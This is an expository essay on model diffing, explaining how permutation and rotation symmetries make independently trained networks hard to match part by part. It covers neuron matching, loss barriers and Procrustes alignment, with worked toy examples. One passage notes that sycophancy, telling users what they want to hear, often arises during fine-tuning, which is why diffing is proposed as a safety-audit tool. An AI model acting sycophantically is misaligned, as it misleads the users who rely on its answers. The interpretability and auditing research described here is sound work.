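# Why independently trained neural networks are hard to compare part by part

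## What a comparison of two networks needs, and why separate training removes it

An artificial neural network passes numbers through a series of layers to compute its output. Each layer contains many neurons, and each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results and applies a simple non-linear function. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them, example by example, until the outputs are good. A number called the seed fixes the random choices of a training run, mainly the initial weights and the order of the data. Runs that differ only in their seed tend to produce networks that perform about equally well. In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained four copies of one image classifier from different random initial weights, and each correctly labelled between 58.65 and 58.84 per cent of the test images. It is much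 harder to determine whether the four networks also learned the same internal parts.

Most large language models are transformers. For each token of a text (roughly, each word), a transformer keeps a vector, called the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. Besides neurons, its layers contain attention heads, which carry information from one token's position to another. Neurons and heads are components, meaning parts that a researcher can identify by location, such as "head 3 of layer 21", and remove to see the effect.

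### What diffing subtracts

Diffing means finding and explaining the internal differences between two networks, beyond the difference in their outputs. The name comes from software, where a diff lists the lines that changed between two versions of a program, so that a reviewer does not have to reread the whole program. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, trace the idea to OpenAI's Clarity team, which posed the problem in 2018 in the hope that an auditor could judge a model's safety from how it had changed since the last version in use. Much of the work concerns fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on new data. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, explain that this is because troubling behaviours such as sycophancy, or telling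 users what they want to hear, often arise at that stage.

*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) uses the word more loosely, to include methods that compare only two models' replies to the same prompts. Replies are easy to compare because both models write in the same language, but they do not show where in either network a change lies.

Diffing the insides of two networks mostly means subtracting, and the simplest things to subtract are the weights. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes a method called Watch the Weights, which subtracts each layer's original weights from its fine-tuned weights and extracts the directions in which the change is strongest. The same paper describes the Activation Difference Lens, which works on activations, the values that a network's internal variables take for a given input. It runs both models on the same generic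 text and averages the difference in activations over the first few tokens. Researchers also delete a component from each model and compare how much worse the output gets. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) does this with groups of attention heads, and reports that deleting the same groups changes performance far more in a fine-tuned model than in the original model.

All of these subtractions presuppose a correspondence, a map saying which component, direction or feature of one network plays the role of which in the other. (A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, usually taken to be a direction in activation space.) Subtracting the weight in row 7 of one matrix from the weight in row 7 of another is informative only if row 7 belongs to the same neuron in both. For a model and its fine-tuned version, the obvious map matches component *i* of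 one with component *i* of the other. Reviewers will often want to compare models that have no such obvious map. New releases frequently have a new architecture, as *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) notes, so the two networks may not even have the same number of layers.

### Two neurons in a different order

A network with two neurons is enough to show what goes wrong under a bad map. The function ReLU leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative numbers into zero. Let network A compute

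A(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

Network A has input weights (1, −1) and output weights (2, −1). For positive x, only the first neuron is active and the output is 2x. For negative x, only the second is active and the output is x. Network B is A with its two neurons swapped, so its input weights are (−1, 1) and its output weights are (−1, 2). The sum has the same two terms in the other order, so B(x) equals A(x) for every x.

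| Quantity (neuron 1, neuron 2) | A | B | B − A as numbered | B − A after swapping B back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input weights | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) | (−2, 2) | (0, 0) |
| Output weights | (2, −1) | (−1, 2) | (−3, 3) | (0, 0) |
| Activations at x = 3 | (3, 0) | (0, 3) | (−3, 3) | (0, 0) |
| Fall in output at x = 3 when the neuron is removed | (6, 0) | (0, 6) | (−6, 6) | (0, 0) |

Every subtraction gives a large difference, even though the two networks compute the same function. Each weight appears to have changed by more than its own size, and neuron 1, on which A's whole output depended at x = 3, appears to have lost that role.

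The mismatch is worse when the networks really differ, because it hides the difference. Suppose that B also contained one real change, an output weight of 3 where it now has 2. Subtracting neurons with the same number gives (−2, 2) for the input weights and (−3, 4) for the output weights, and you can't tell from those four figures which weight really changed. With the neurons swapped back, the differences are (0, 0) and (1, 0), so the only nonzero figure is the real change.

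Averaging fails in the same way. The mean of the two sets of input weights is (0, 0) and the mean of the output weights is (½, ½). Neither neuron receives a signal, so the average of two identical functions outputs zero everywhere. Full-sized networks behave similarly. In *Parle* (2017), a naive average of separately trained copies of a network had close to 90 per cent validation error. Reordering the filters (the neurons of an image network) to match those of one copy before averaging reduced the error to 18.7 per cent. But *REPAIR* (2022) shows that even after this kind of alignment, the neurons in the deeper layers of the averaged network hardly vary with the input unless a further correction restores their range.

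The swap is an instance of permutation symmetry, which means that reordering the neurons of a layer, together with their weights, leaves the network's function unchanged. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, credit the observation to Robert Hecht-Nielsen in 1990 and give a short derivation. A layer's activations are h = σ(Wx + b), where W holds the input weights, b holds the constant added for each neuron, and σ is the non-linear function. The next layer receives Vh, where V holds that layer's weights. If P is a matrix that reorders the neurons, replacing W by PW, b by Pb and V by VPᵀ changes the activations to Ph, because σ acts on each neuron separately. The next layer then receives VPᵀPh, which equals Vh because PᵀP is the identity matrix.

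A layer of n neurons has n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1 such orderings. The toy network has two, while a layer of 512 neurons has more than 10^1,166. Because each layer can be shuffled separately, the total for a network is the product of its layers' counts. Ainsworth and colleagues arrive at 10^3,498 equivalent orderings for a plain network with three layers of 512 neurons, and at 10^55,109 for ResNet50, a widely used image classifier. They put the number of atoms in the observable universe at no more than 10^82. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's input weights by ten and dividing its output weight by ten also leaves the network's output unchanged.

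### What a fine-tuned model inherits

Training is equally likely to produce any of these orderings. The usual schemes draw the initial weights of every neuron in a layer from the same distribution, so no order is likelier than another at the start. The usual update rules then treat all neurons alike, regardless of their position in the list. Shuffling the initial neurons and then training therefore gives the same network as training first and then shuffling (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025, *Independence Tests for Language Models*). This would not hold if, say, the learning rate depended on a neuron's position. The seed alone therefore determines which of the equivalent networks a run produces. Even if two runs with separate seeds learned exactly the same set of neurons, their orders would be unrelated, and on average only one neuron per layer would be in the same position in both networks,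 however large the layer.

Fine-tuning begins from the parent's trained weights instead. Each neuron starts as a copy of the parent's neuron with the same number and changes in small steps, and nothing in the process renumbers the neurons. Zhu and colleagues tested whether the numbering survives, using 21 public language models that share the architecture of Meta's Llama-7B. For a pair of models, they matched the neurons in each layer by the similarity of their weights and measured how well the matched neurons' numbers agreed. The numbers agreed far beyond chance in all 69 pairs with a common ancestor. For Llama 2 and the descendants that they list individually, the probability of such agreement by chance was below 2.2 × 10^−308, about the smallest positive number that standard computer arithmetic can represent at full precision. One of these descendants, Llemma, had been trained on another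 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2.

Between Llama 2 and models trained independently of it, the same probability lay between 0.16 and 0.60, which is what unrelated orderings should produce. Zhu and colleagues also trained two models with the same architecture and data but different initial weights and data orders. At four points between 100 million and 18 billion tokens, the probability stayed between 0.64 and 0.82. Eighteen billion tokens is a short run for a language model, but since the symmetry holds at every step, there is no reason to expect longer training to align the numbering. Similarity in outputs is a poor guide to whether two models share a numbering. CodeLlama, a descendant of Llama 2, differs from it more in its next-token predictions than two of the unrelated models do.

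A component can keep its number but change its role, so removal experiments give stronger evidence. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied how Llama-7B keeps track of objects, such as which item is in Box F after reading a list of boxes and their contents. They found 72 attention heads that match the full model's accuracy when all other heads are neutralised. They then kept only the heads in the same 72 positions in three fine-tuned versions of the model. These heads retained 97 per cent of the full accuracy in a version tuned on conversations, and 89 and 88 per cent in two versions tuned on arithmetic. Random sets of 72 heads scored almost zero. A new search in the arithmetic models found 175 heads, roughly the original set plus new ones, so fine-tuning had added to the mechanism without moving it.

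The correspondence that networks inherit from shared training is limited. Barez and colleagues warn that even between two checkpoints (saved states) of a single training run, a feature has "no automatic counterpart", because feature directions drift and an algorithm can move from one set of components to another while the model's ability stays the same. How much training two networks share also matters. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang, 2020) measured performance along a straight line between the weights of two image classifiers. Performance held up when both had been fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights, but collapsed when both had been trained from random weights, even if they had started from the same ones. Sharing initial weights therefore does little to keep two networks comparable. In experiments by Jonathan Frankle and colleagues,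 which Barez and colleagues summarise, copies of a network that split off early in training could end up in separate regions of low error, while copies that split off later tended to stay in the same region. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) points to a related finding, that the reorderings which align two networks are least stable early in training.

Independently trained networks each start from their own random initialisation and share no trained weights. Neither initialisation nor training links neuron 7 of one network to neuron 7 of the other.

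### Whether a map exists, and whether anyone can find it

A map between two networks' neurons can exist even when the numbering does not provide it. Shuffling the neurons of a fine-tuned model leaves its function intact, and every neuron still has a counterpart in the parent, but the numbers no longer identify it. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) finds that direct comparisons of weights become much worse at recognising a descendant, or fail outright, after disguises of this kind. The paper's own test multiplies a block's output weights by its input weights, a product that shuffling does not change. (In the toy example, it is 2·1 + (−1)·(−1) = 3 for both A and B.) The test can show that two models are related, but it does not identify which neuron to subtract from which in a diff.

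Whether a correspondence exists is therefore a separate question from whether it can be found. A correspondence may exist but be too hard to find. Two neurons can be ordered in only two ways, but 512 neurons can be ordered in 512! ways, far too many to try. Ainsworth and colleagues prove that finding the best joint reordering of several layers is computationally intractable in general, although approximate matching algorithms often do well within minutes. A procedure can also report a correspondence where none exists, because if it must give every neuron a partner, it will always return a full list of pairs. Li and colleagues imagine one network that uses six neurons to represent human faces and another that uses five. The sixth neuron has no equivalent, so the procedure will pair it with one that is almost unrelated.

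Research on what separately trained networks have in common is older than diffing. Barez and colleagues keep the two apart because most of the older work scores the overall similarity of two sets of activations and does not identify particular changes. But that work has supplied most of the evidence on why counterparts are missing, and researchers have proposed four explanations. The most optimistic is that the parts match but are in a different order, as in the toy example. The second is that the networks hold the same information in rotated coordinates, so that one neuron corresponds to a blend of many. The third is superposition, the storage of more features than there are neurons, in which case both networks would have the same features but mix them differently across their neurons. The fourth is that the networks compute their answers in different ways, and that some parts of each have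 no counterpart in the other.

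## The view that the parts match once neurons are reordered

If separately trained networks differ only in the order of their neurons, a map between them is a list of pairs, and diffing can begin once someone finds the list. In *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021) made this idea testable by conjecturing that most solutions reached by ordinary training lie in a single region of low error once each network's neurons are suitably reordered. Their claim concerns the error of whole networks. In *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026) state the version that matters for diffing, which is that a layer often learns essentially the same features in every run, and the runs differ mainly in which neuron carries which feature.

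### The barrier between two solutions

Training reduces a measure of error called the loss. Let θ_A and θ_B be the full lists of weights of two networks with the same architecture, and let L(θ) be the loss of the network with weights θ. Mixing the two lists in the proportions 1 − λ and λ gives a network for every λ between 0 and 1, and together these networks form a straight line from A to B. The loss barrier is the largest amount by which the loss on this line exceeds the same mixture of the two endpoint losses:

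B(θ_A, θ_B) = max over λ of [L((1 − λ)θ_A + λθ_B) − (1 − λ)L(θ_A) − λL(θ_B)].

Two networks with a barrier near zero are "linearly mode connected", and researchers describe them as lying in the same basin. Reordering neurons can remove a barrier, as the two-neuron networks A and B from the previous section show. If the target is the function that both compute, and the loss is the mean squared error on the inputs 3 and −3, both networks have a loss of zero. The network halfway between them outputs 0 where it should output 6 and −3, so its loss, and the barrier, is (36 + 9)/2 = 22.5. Swapping B's neurons back makes its weights identical to A's, and the barrier disappears.

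The formal version of the conjecture applies only to networks above some width (the number of neurons per layer). Entezari and colleagues leave aside the other symmetry of ReLU networks, the rescaling of a neuron's input and output weights, because training tends to balance those weights anyway, whereas it doesn't favor any particular ordering of the neurons.

Even with a single hidden layer, an exhaustive search was practical only up to 24 neurons. The researchers therefore took one trained network, made randomly shuffled copies of it, for which the conjecture holds by construction, and compared the barriers between these copies with those between separately trained networks. Across more than 3,000 networks of different widths and depths, the two sets of barriers behaved almost identically. In both, the barrier first rose and then fell as the layers became wider, and it rose steeply with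 depth.

The resemblance is weaker evidence than it seems because, as Ainsworth and colleagues object, it would also appear if separate runs found many different solutions. Shuffled copies and networks that really differ would both have high barriers. Entezari and colleagues also searched for good reorderings by trial and error. The search removed the barrier for some shallow networks but failed on deep ones, which leaves open whether good reorderings exist for those.

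They do prove one case, for networks with a single hidden layer of h neurons and random, untrained weights. For any given input, the neurons of one network can be reordered so that averaging the two networks' weights gives an output close to the average of their outputs. The error bound shrinks roughly as h^(−1/(2d+4)), where d is the number of input values. For a small image of 28 × 28 pixels, d is 784 and the exponent is −1/1572, so halving the bound would take about 10^473 times as many neurons. The bound is therefore uninformative for networks of practical size.

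### Matching neurons as an assignment problem

A direct test of the conjecture needs a method for finding the reordering. The standard one, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2015, runs both networks on the same inputs and computes the correlation between every neuron of A and every neuron of B in the same layer. Matching the neurons then means choosing one entry from each row and each column of the resulting table so that the sum is as large as possible. Mathematicians call this the assignment problem, after the task of assigning workers to jobs, and fast exact algorithms for it have existed since the 1950s. Here is a layer of three neurons:

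| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| A3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Taking the largest entry in each row pairs both A1 and A2 with B1 and leaves B2 unmatched, so the result is not a reordering. Pairing A1 with B1 first and then matching the rest gives a total of 0.9 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 1.4. The best matching pairs A1 with B2, A2 with B1 and A3 with B3, for a total of 0.8 + 0.85 + 0.3 = 1.95. Pairing A1 with B2 lowers its correlation by 0.1 but frees B1 for A2, whose correlation rises from 0.2 to 0.85.

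The best matching still pairs A3 with B3, although nothing in B resembles A3. A reader can't detect this from the total, since 1.95 over three pairs is a respectable average of 0.65. Someone preparing a diff could discard every pair below, say, 0.5. The remaining pairs would be more trustworthy, but they would no longer form a reordering, and someone averaging the networks would not know how to average the two leftover neurons.

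### The three algorithms of Git Re-Basin

Ainsworth and colleagues developed three ways to find the reordering. The first, activation matching, is close to the method above. It records every neuron's activations over the training data and finds, for each layer, the reordering of B's neurons that minimises the squared difference from A's activations. Each layer is a separate assignment problem, so the order chosen for one layer does not affect the others.

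Weight matching needs no data. It looks for the reordering of B's neurons that brings B's weights as close as possible to A's. The layers can't be matched independently, because reordering one layer moves the rows of its own weight matrix and the columns of the next one. Ainsworth and colleagues proved this joint problem intractable in general, so they solve it approximately. They hold the order of every layer but one fixed. In that layer, they score each possible pairing of a neuron from A with one from B by multiplying each incoming and outgoing weight by its counterpart and adding up the products. An assignment algorithm then picks the order with the highest total score. The procedure visits the layers in random order and repeats until nothing changes.

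In the two-neuron networks, A's first neuron scores 1·(−1) + 2·(−1) = −3 with B's first and 1·1 + 2·2 = 5 with B's second. A's second neuron scores 2 with B's first and −3 with B's second. Keeping the order gives a total of −6 and swapping gives 7, so the algorithm correctly swaps the neurons. It also works on full-scale networks when a right answer exists. Given a network and a randomly shuffled copy, it recovered the exact shuffle in three or four passes over the layers.

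The third algorithm searches for the reordering of B that gives the average of the two networks the lowest loss. It keeps a set of auxiliary weights, which start as a copy of A's and can take any values. At each step, it uses weight matching to find the reordering of B closest to the auxiliary weights, averages that reordered B with A and measures the loss of the average. Gradient-based training needs to make small changes, and a reordering cannot change by small amounts, so the algorithm applies the correction to the auxiliary weights as if the reordering step were not there. This is called a straight-through estimator. The third algorithm gave the lowest barriers but was by far the slowest. Weight matching gave barriers almost as low and took 3 seconds for a small network and about three minutes for the largest.

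All three algorithms removed the barrier between plain networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. In their main result, Ainsworth and colleagues used weight matching to reach a zero barrier between two independently trained ResNet20s, image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They believed nobody had done this before with ResNets. It took networks 32 times the usual width, with roughly a thousand times as many weights, because the number of weights grows with the square of the width. At the usual width, a barrier remained. On ImageNet, a much larger and harder set of photographs, matching reduced the barrier between two ResNet50s by 67 per cent.

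Ainsworth and colleagues could not find a reordering that connected two networks early in their training, but the barrier fell gradually as training went on. They also list other failures, including networks trained with an unsuitable learning rate and ConvNeXt, an image architecture that allows few reorderings.

In *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin*, Franke, Heinrich and colleagues (2025) later trained 1,600 plain networks on CIFAR-10 and could not reproduce the finding that reordered networks can be averaged without losing accuracy. They used a third-party version of the code, which may explain the failure. In *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity*, Zhan, Li and Wu analysed networks with a single hidden layer mathematically and found that, even after the best reordering, the barrier falls, rises and falls again as width increases,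 a pattern called "double descent".

### Two identical functions that no reordering connects

Ainsworth and colleagues also constructed a case in which no reordering works. The task is to determine whether a point (x₁, x₂) in a square around the origin has a negative x₁ and a positive x₂. Two networks, each with two hidden layers of two neurons, solve it perfectly. Both compute −ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₂) and output yes when the result is not negative. Network A checks x₂ in its first layer, passing x₁ through unchanged, and checks x₁ in its second. Network B checks x₁ first and x₂ second.

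Two layers of two neurons allow four reorderings, and none of them gives a straight line between A and B without a barrier. In the original order, for example, the first-layer weights of A and B are exact opposites, so their average is zero and the averaged network's output doesn't depend on its input. Yet the two networks have the same parts. Each check in A has an exact counterpart in B, but in a different layer, so a method that matches neurons layer by layer won't find it.

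Ainsworth and colleagues wrote these weights by hand, whereas the conjecture covers only solutions that training is likely to reach. They conclude that the usual training methods must tend to reach solutions that can be connected, but do not know why.

### Repairing the averaged network

Averaging fails on ordinary deep networks even after careful matching, and *REPAIR* traces much of the failure to the way averaging reduces the variance of neurons' inputs. In the first layer, a neuron's input in the averaged network is the mean of the inputs to the two neurons it came from. If these inputs have equal variance and a correlation of r, the variance of their mean is (1 + r)/2 times the original. Perfectly correlated inputs would lose no variance, but for typical matched neurons r was only about 0.4, which leaves 70 per cent. If every layer lost the same proportion, less than 3 per cent would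 remain after ten layers. The calculation is exact only for the first layer, but a cumulative loss like this would explain the nearly constant deep layers mentioned earlier.

The repair rescales each neuron of the averaged network so that its mean and standard deviation over about 5,000 training examples equal the averages of those values in the two original networks. For two ResNet18s with 95.5 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, this raised the averaged network's accuracy from 66.0 to 94.1 per cent. For ResNet50 on ImageNet, accuracy rose from below 1 per cent to 56.5 per cent, still about 20 points below the original networks.

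It also explains why Git Re-Basin succeeded where earlier attempts on ResNets had not. Ainsworth and colleagues had replaced the usual batch normalisation in their CIFAR-10 networks with layer normalisation. Batch normalisation applies a fixed scaling once training is over, while layer normalisation rescales the activations for every input and so keeps the shrinkage from building up. At eight times the usual width, the average of two matched ResNet20s reached 90.3 per cent accuracy with layer normalisation and 32.3 per cent with batch normalisation. After the repair, both exceeded 93 per cent.

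The repair improved the averaged ResNet50 from useless to moderately good without changing which neurons were paired, so a high barrier is poor evidence that the pairs are wrong.

### From averaging weights to matching roles

A low barrier doesn't establish that the neurons are paired correctly, because very wide networks can be averaged with little loss of accuracy even without matching. This is surprising, since averaging the weights of two neurons that do unrelated jobs would be expected to spoil both. Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025) reported the result in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, using independently trained image classifiers. For ResNet-20 at 32 times the usual width, the average was only 2.7 percentage points less accurate than the originals. After weight matching, the gap was 5.1 points, although the results varied too much to show that matching did harm. Shuffling the neurons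 at random before averaging also left the accuracy high.

In these wide networks, most neurons in a layer are nearly inactive, and the active neurons of one network are mostly in different positions from those of the other. Each network's weights also produce little output when applied to the other's activations. The weight-averaged network therefore contains both networks, each at reduced strength, and behaves like an ensemble of the two.

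For example, suppose network P has four neurons with input weights (1, −1, 0, 0) and output weights (2, −1, 0, 0), and Q has input weights (0, 0, 1, −1) and output weights (0, 0, 2, −1). Both compute the same function as the earlier two-neuron networks. Their average has input weights (½, −½, ½, −½) and output weights (1, −½, 1, −½). It outputs 3 where P and Q output 6, and −1.5 where they output −3, so it computes their function at half the scale. In a classifier, halving all the scores does not change which class wins. It does change the loss, so Ito and colleagues correct the scale before they report a low loss barrier. The averaging paired every working neuron with an idle one, so it would have succeeded equally well if Q had computed the same function with two neurons quite unlike P's.

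When networks designed to break the symmetry between neurons can be averaged without prior matching, Bürgin and colleagues take this as a sign that each feature has a fixed neuron. But the networks of Ito and colleagues had no such design, and random shuffling did them little harm, so successful averaging alone cannot establish that each feature has a fixed neuron.

*Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) supports the same point with a mathematical result about linear networks, which have no ReLU or other non-linear function. The zero-loss solutions of these networks can form separate regions. Reordering one network's neurons can move it into the same region as another network, where a path of zero loss, not necessarily straight, connects the two. Whether a reordering does this depends only on whether it amounts to an odd or an even number of swaps. Half of all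 reorderings therefore work, and they cannot all correctly match neurons by role.

Defenders of the reordering view can reasonably reply that Ito and colleagues used strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights, at six times the strength that Ainsworth and colleagues used for their ResNets. When Ito and colleagues weakened it to a more common level, averaging without matching failed for their deeper networks. Under ordinary conditions, then, matching the neurons turns a useless average into a much better one, so defenders can argue that the matching must have picked up something real about the neurons. They can add that the conjecture concerns wide networks, and that matches in narrow ones are bound to be rough.

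The reply shows that matched neurons are more alike than random pairs, but diffing requires them to be much more alike than that. If two matched neurons have equal variance and a correlation of 0.4, subtracting one's activations from the other's leaves a signal with 2 × (1 − 0.4) = 1.2 times the variance of either neuron. A barrier is also a single number for a whole network, so twenty false pairs among a thousand good ones might barely change it, and those twenty could be the neurons a reviewer is looking for. Judging individual pairs requires examining them directly, and the later section on counterparts reports how many pass that examination.

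If matched neurons really play the same role, matching A to B and then B to C should give the same result as matching A to C directly. The formal conjecture suggests this consistency because it gives each network one reordering that has to work with every other network. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) finds that the evidence up to then supported only a weaker claim, in which each pair of networks may need its own reordering. It also reports that one reordering can keep two networks aligned throughout their training, and that barriers among three networks shrink as the networks get wider. Agreement among many wide networks therefore remained possible, but nobody had yet demonstrated it.

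Bürgin and colleagues study how to give neurons fixed identities from the start. One design sets some of each neuron's incoming weights to random constants that are the same in every run, so that neurons are no longer interchangeable. This can fail when neighbouring pixels carry nearly the same information, because a neuron with a fixed weight on one pixel can read the information from the next, and any neuron can still take on any role. Whether the design works depends on how large the weights must be for a given neuron to play a given role. Training tends to favour small weights, so if exchanging roles would require much larger ones, the same feature should end up in the same neuron in every run. Developers would have to choose such a design before training, so it cannot be used to compare models that already exist.

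Ainsworth and colleagues found that none of the algorithms they tried could match thin networks by reordering neurons, even though thin networks trained much like wide ones. They suspected that reordering is a special case of a more general linear relationship between the activations of separately trained networks, in which a neuron in one network corresponds to a weighted blend of neurons in the other. This relationship would reduce to plain reordering only when the layers are infinitely wide.

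## The view that the parts match once the coordinates are rotated

Two networks can hold exactly the same information even if each coordinate of one is a blend of several coordinates of the other. Suppose that network A has two internal coordinates, a₁ and a₂, which vary independently and by equal amounts. Network B holds the same pair turned by 45 degrees:

b₁ = (a₁ − a₂)/√2 and b₂ = (a₁ + a₂)/√2.

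B has lost nothing, since adding b₁ and b₂ and dividing by √2 gives back a₁. But the correlations between the two networks' coordinates are mediocre:

| | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| a₂ | −0.71 | 0.71 |

Neither of the two possible reorderings gives a pair with a correlation above 0.71. Subtracting b₁ from a₁ leaves a difference with about 0.59 times the variance of a₁, all of it spurious. Rotating B back by 45 degrees raises both correlations to 1 and reduces both differences to zero. Reordering does much worse in larger spaces. After a random rotation of 512 coordinates, a typical correlation between an old coordinate and a new one is about 1/√512, or 0.04.

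According to the rotation view, separately trained networks differ mainly by a rotation of their coordinates, which is a matrix R for which RᵀR is the identity. The term "rotation" here also covers reflections. Reordering the coordinates is a special case, so the rotation view is more permissive than the reordering view. It is still restrictive, because rotations preserve lengths and angles. If two feature directions are 60 degrees apart in one network, their counterparts must be 60 degrees apart in the other.

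### Turning the residual stream

Transformers permit rotations because of the way their layers use the residual stream. A layer reads the stream vector x through a matrix W_in, computes something from the result, and adds its output to the stream through a matrix W_out:

x_new = x + W_out·f(W_in·N(x)).

Here f is the function the layer computes, and N is a normalisation step that keeps the numbers at a manageable scale. Rotating the stream by R makes it carry Rx instead of x. To compensate, W_in is replaced by W_in·Rᵀ and W_out by R·W_out. If N(Rx) = R·N(x), the layer receives W_in·Rᵀ·R·N(x), which equals the original W_in·N(x). The value of f is therefore unchanged, and the layer adds R times its old output, so the stream after the layer is R times the old one. The same holds for every layer. If the matrix that turns tokens into vectors also gets the factor R, and the matrix that turns vectors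 into predictions gets the factor Rᵀ, the network's outputs stay the same for every input.

The condition on N holds for RMSNorm, a common form of normalisation, when it has a single scale factor. RMSNorm divides x by the root mean square of its coordinates, which depends only on the vector's length, and rotations don't change length. Most models also multiply each coordinate by its own learned factor, but one can move those factors into W_in before rotating. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the coordinates, and *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) shows that one can move that step into the neighbouring matrices too. Without normalisation, any invertible matrix could replace R, including ones that stretch the space.

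Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tested the symmetry on a language model with 200 million parameters. They multiplied a random rotation into every matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream. The loss was about 3.02 before the rotation and changed only slightly, by less than it varies between seeds.

All the layers add to the same stream, so this symmetry allows only one rotation for the whole network. If matching two networks takes a different rotation at each layer, the symmetry does not explain the difference between them.

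### Further freedom inside each attention head

An attention head computes how much one token should draw on another by taking the inner product of a query vector W_Q·x from the first and a key vector W_K·y from the second, which equals xᵀW_QᵀW_K·y. This score depends on the two matrices only through their product W_QᵀW_K. If M is any invertible matrix, replacing W_Q by M·W_Q and W_K by (Mᵀ)⁻¹·W_K leaves the product unchanged, because Mᵀ and its inverse cancel. The head then moves information through a value matrix W_V and an output matrix W_O, which can be transformed in a similar way without changing their product W_O·W_V. In *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) consider the case where M is a rotation, which can be different for each head.

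Many current language models reduce this freedom through rotary position encoding. It groups the coordinates of queries and keys into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle that grows with the token's position, so that the inner product depends on the distance between the tokens. This rotation is applied between the query and key matrices, so M must commute with it. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) shows that M can then only rotate and rescale each pair independently. For a head with 64 coordinates, this reduces the free parameters from 4,096 to 64. *GaugeQuant* (2026) finds the same rotations within pairs when it considers only rotations. Position encoding does not affect the value and output matrices, and *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) confirms that they keep the full freedom of an invertible matrix.

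Subtracting the query matrices of two independently trained heads is therefore meaningless, even when the heads are correctly paired. The products are safer to compare. Theus and colleagues treat them as the canonical description of a head. They first put the two residual streams into the same coordinates, then match heads by the differences between their products.

### Why neurons cannot be rotated

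The neurons between W_in and W_out cannot be rotated this way, because each applies its non-linear function to its own input alone. For example, if two ReLU neurons have inputs (1, −1), ReLU gives (1, 0), and a 45-degree rotation then gives (0.71, 0.71). Rotating first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. The results differ, so later weights cannot undo the rotation. Reordering is harmless because it moves whole neurons without mixing their inputs.

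A privileged basis is a coordinate system that the architecture or training singles out. A layer of neurons has one by construction, so its axes may carry meaning. The residual stream is not guaranteed to have one.

| Part of a transformer | Changes that leave the function intact |
|---|---|
| Neurons in a layer | Reordering; for ReLU, also positive rescaling |
| Attention heads in a layer | Reordering |
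| Query and key coordinates of a head | Any invertible map; with rotary encoding, a turn and rescaling of each pair |
| Value and output coordinates of a head | Any invertible map |
| Residual stream | One rotation shared by all layers |

One-to-one pairing can fail even in the first two rows. Theus and colleagues point out that a ReLU neuron can be split into two that receive, for example, 30 and 70 per cent of its input and together produce the same output. A head can likewise be split into two that have the same attention pattern and each produce a share of the output. One component in A may then correspond exactly to two in B.

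### Finding the rotation

The rotation that brings one set of activations closest to another has an exact formula, known as the solution to the orthogonal Procrustes problem. Let X_A and X_B hold the activations of two networks on the same inputs, with one row per input and a mean of zero in every column. The task is to choose R so that the squared difference between X_A and X_B·R is as small as possible. Expanding the square gives

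‖X_A − X_B·R‖² = ‖X_A‖² + ‖X_B‖² − 2·tr(Rᵀ·X_Bᵀ·X_A),

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Only the last term depends on R, so the trace in it should be as large as possible.

The singular value decomposition writes any matrix as UΣVᵀ, where U and V are rotations and Σ has non-negative numbers, the singular values, on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Applying it to X_Bᵀ·X_A turns the trace into tr(VᵀRᵀU·Σ). The matrix VᵀRᵀU is itself a rotation, so none of its entries can exceed 1, and the trace cannot exceed the sum of the singular values. It reaches that maximum when VᵀRᵀU is the identity, which means

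R = UVᵀ.

In the two-coordinate example, X_Bᵀ·X_A is a multiple of the 45-degree turn, and the formula returns exactly the matrix that undoes that turn. It needs only one decomposition. Theus and colleagues apply the formula to the weights along the residual stream, and Zhang and colleagues use a version of it within each head.

Like neuron matching, Procrustes alignment has the weakness of always returning an answer. If the activations hardly vary in some directions, or vary in ways unrelated to the other network, the corresponding singular values are close to zero. The formula still rotates those directions, but noise determines the rotation.

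### A privileged basis from the optimiser

Rotated copies of a transformer compute the same function, but training isn't necessarily equally likely to produce each of them. In 2022, Tim Dettmers reported that certain coordinates of the residual stream in large transformers reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. If features pointed in arbitrary directions, each would spread across all the coordinates, and no coordinate should stand out.

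Elhage and colleagues found 20 to 60 such outliers among the 1,280 coordinates of a typical layer in their own model. They also measured the kurtosis of the activations, which equals 3 for a bell curve and rises when extreme values are more common. If the feature directions were arbitrary, the kurtosis should be 3. It was far higher, but fell to almost exactly 3 when they measured the same activations in randomly rotated coordinates.

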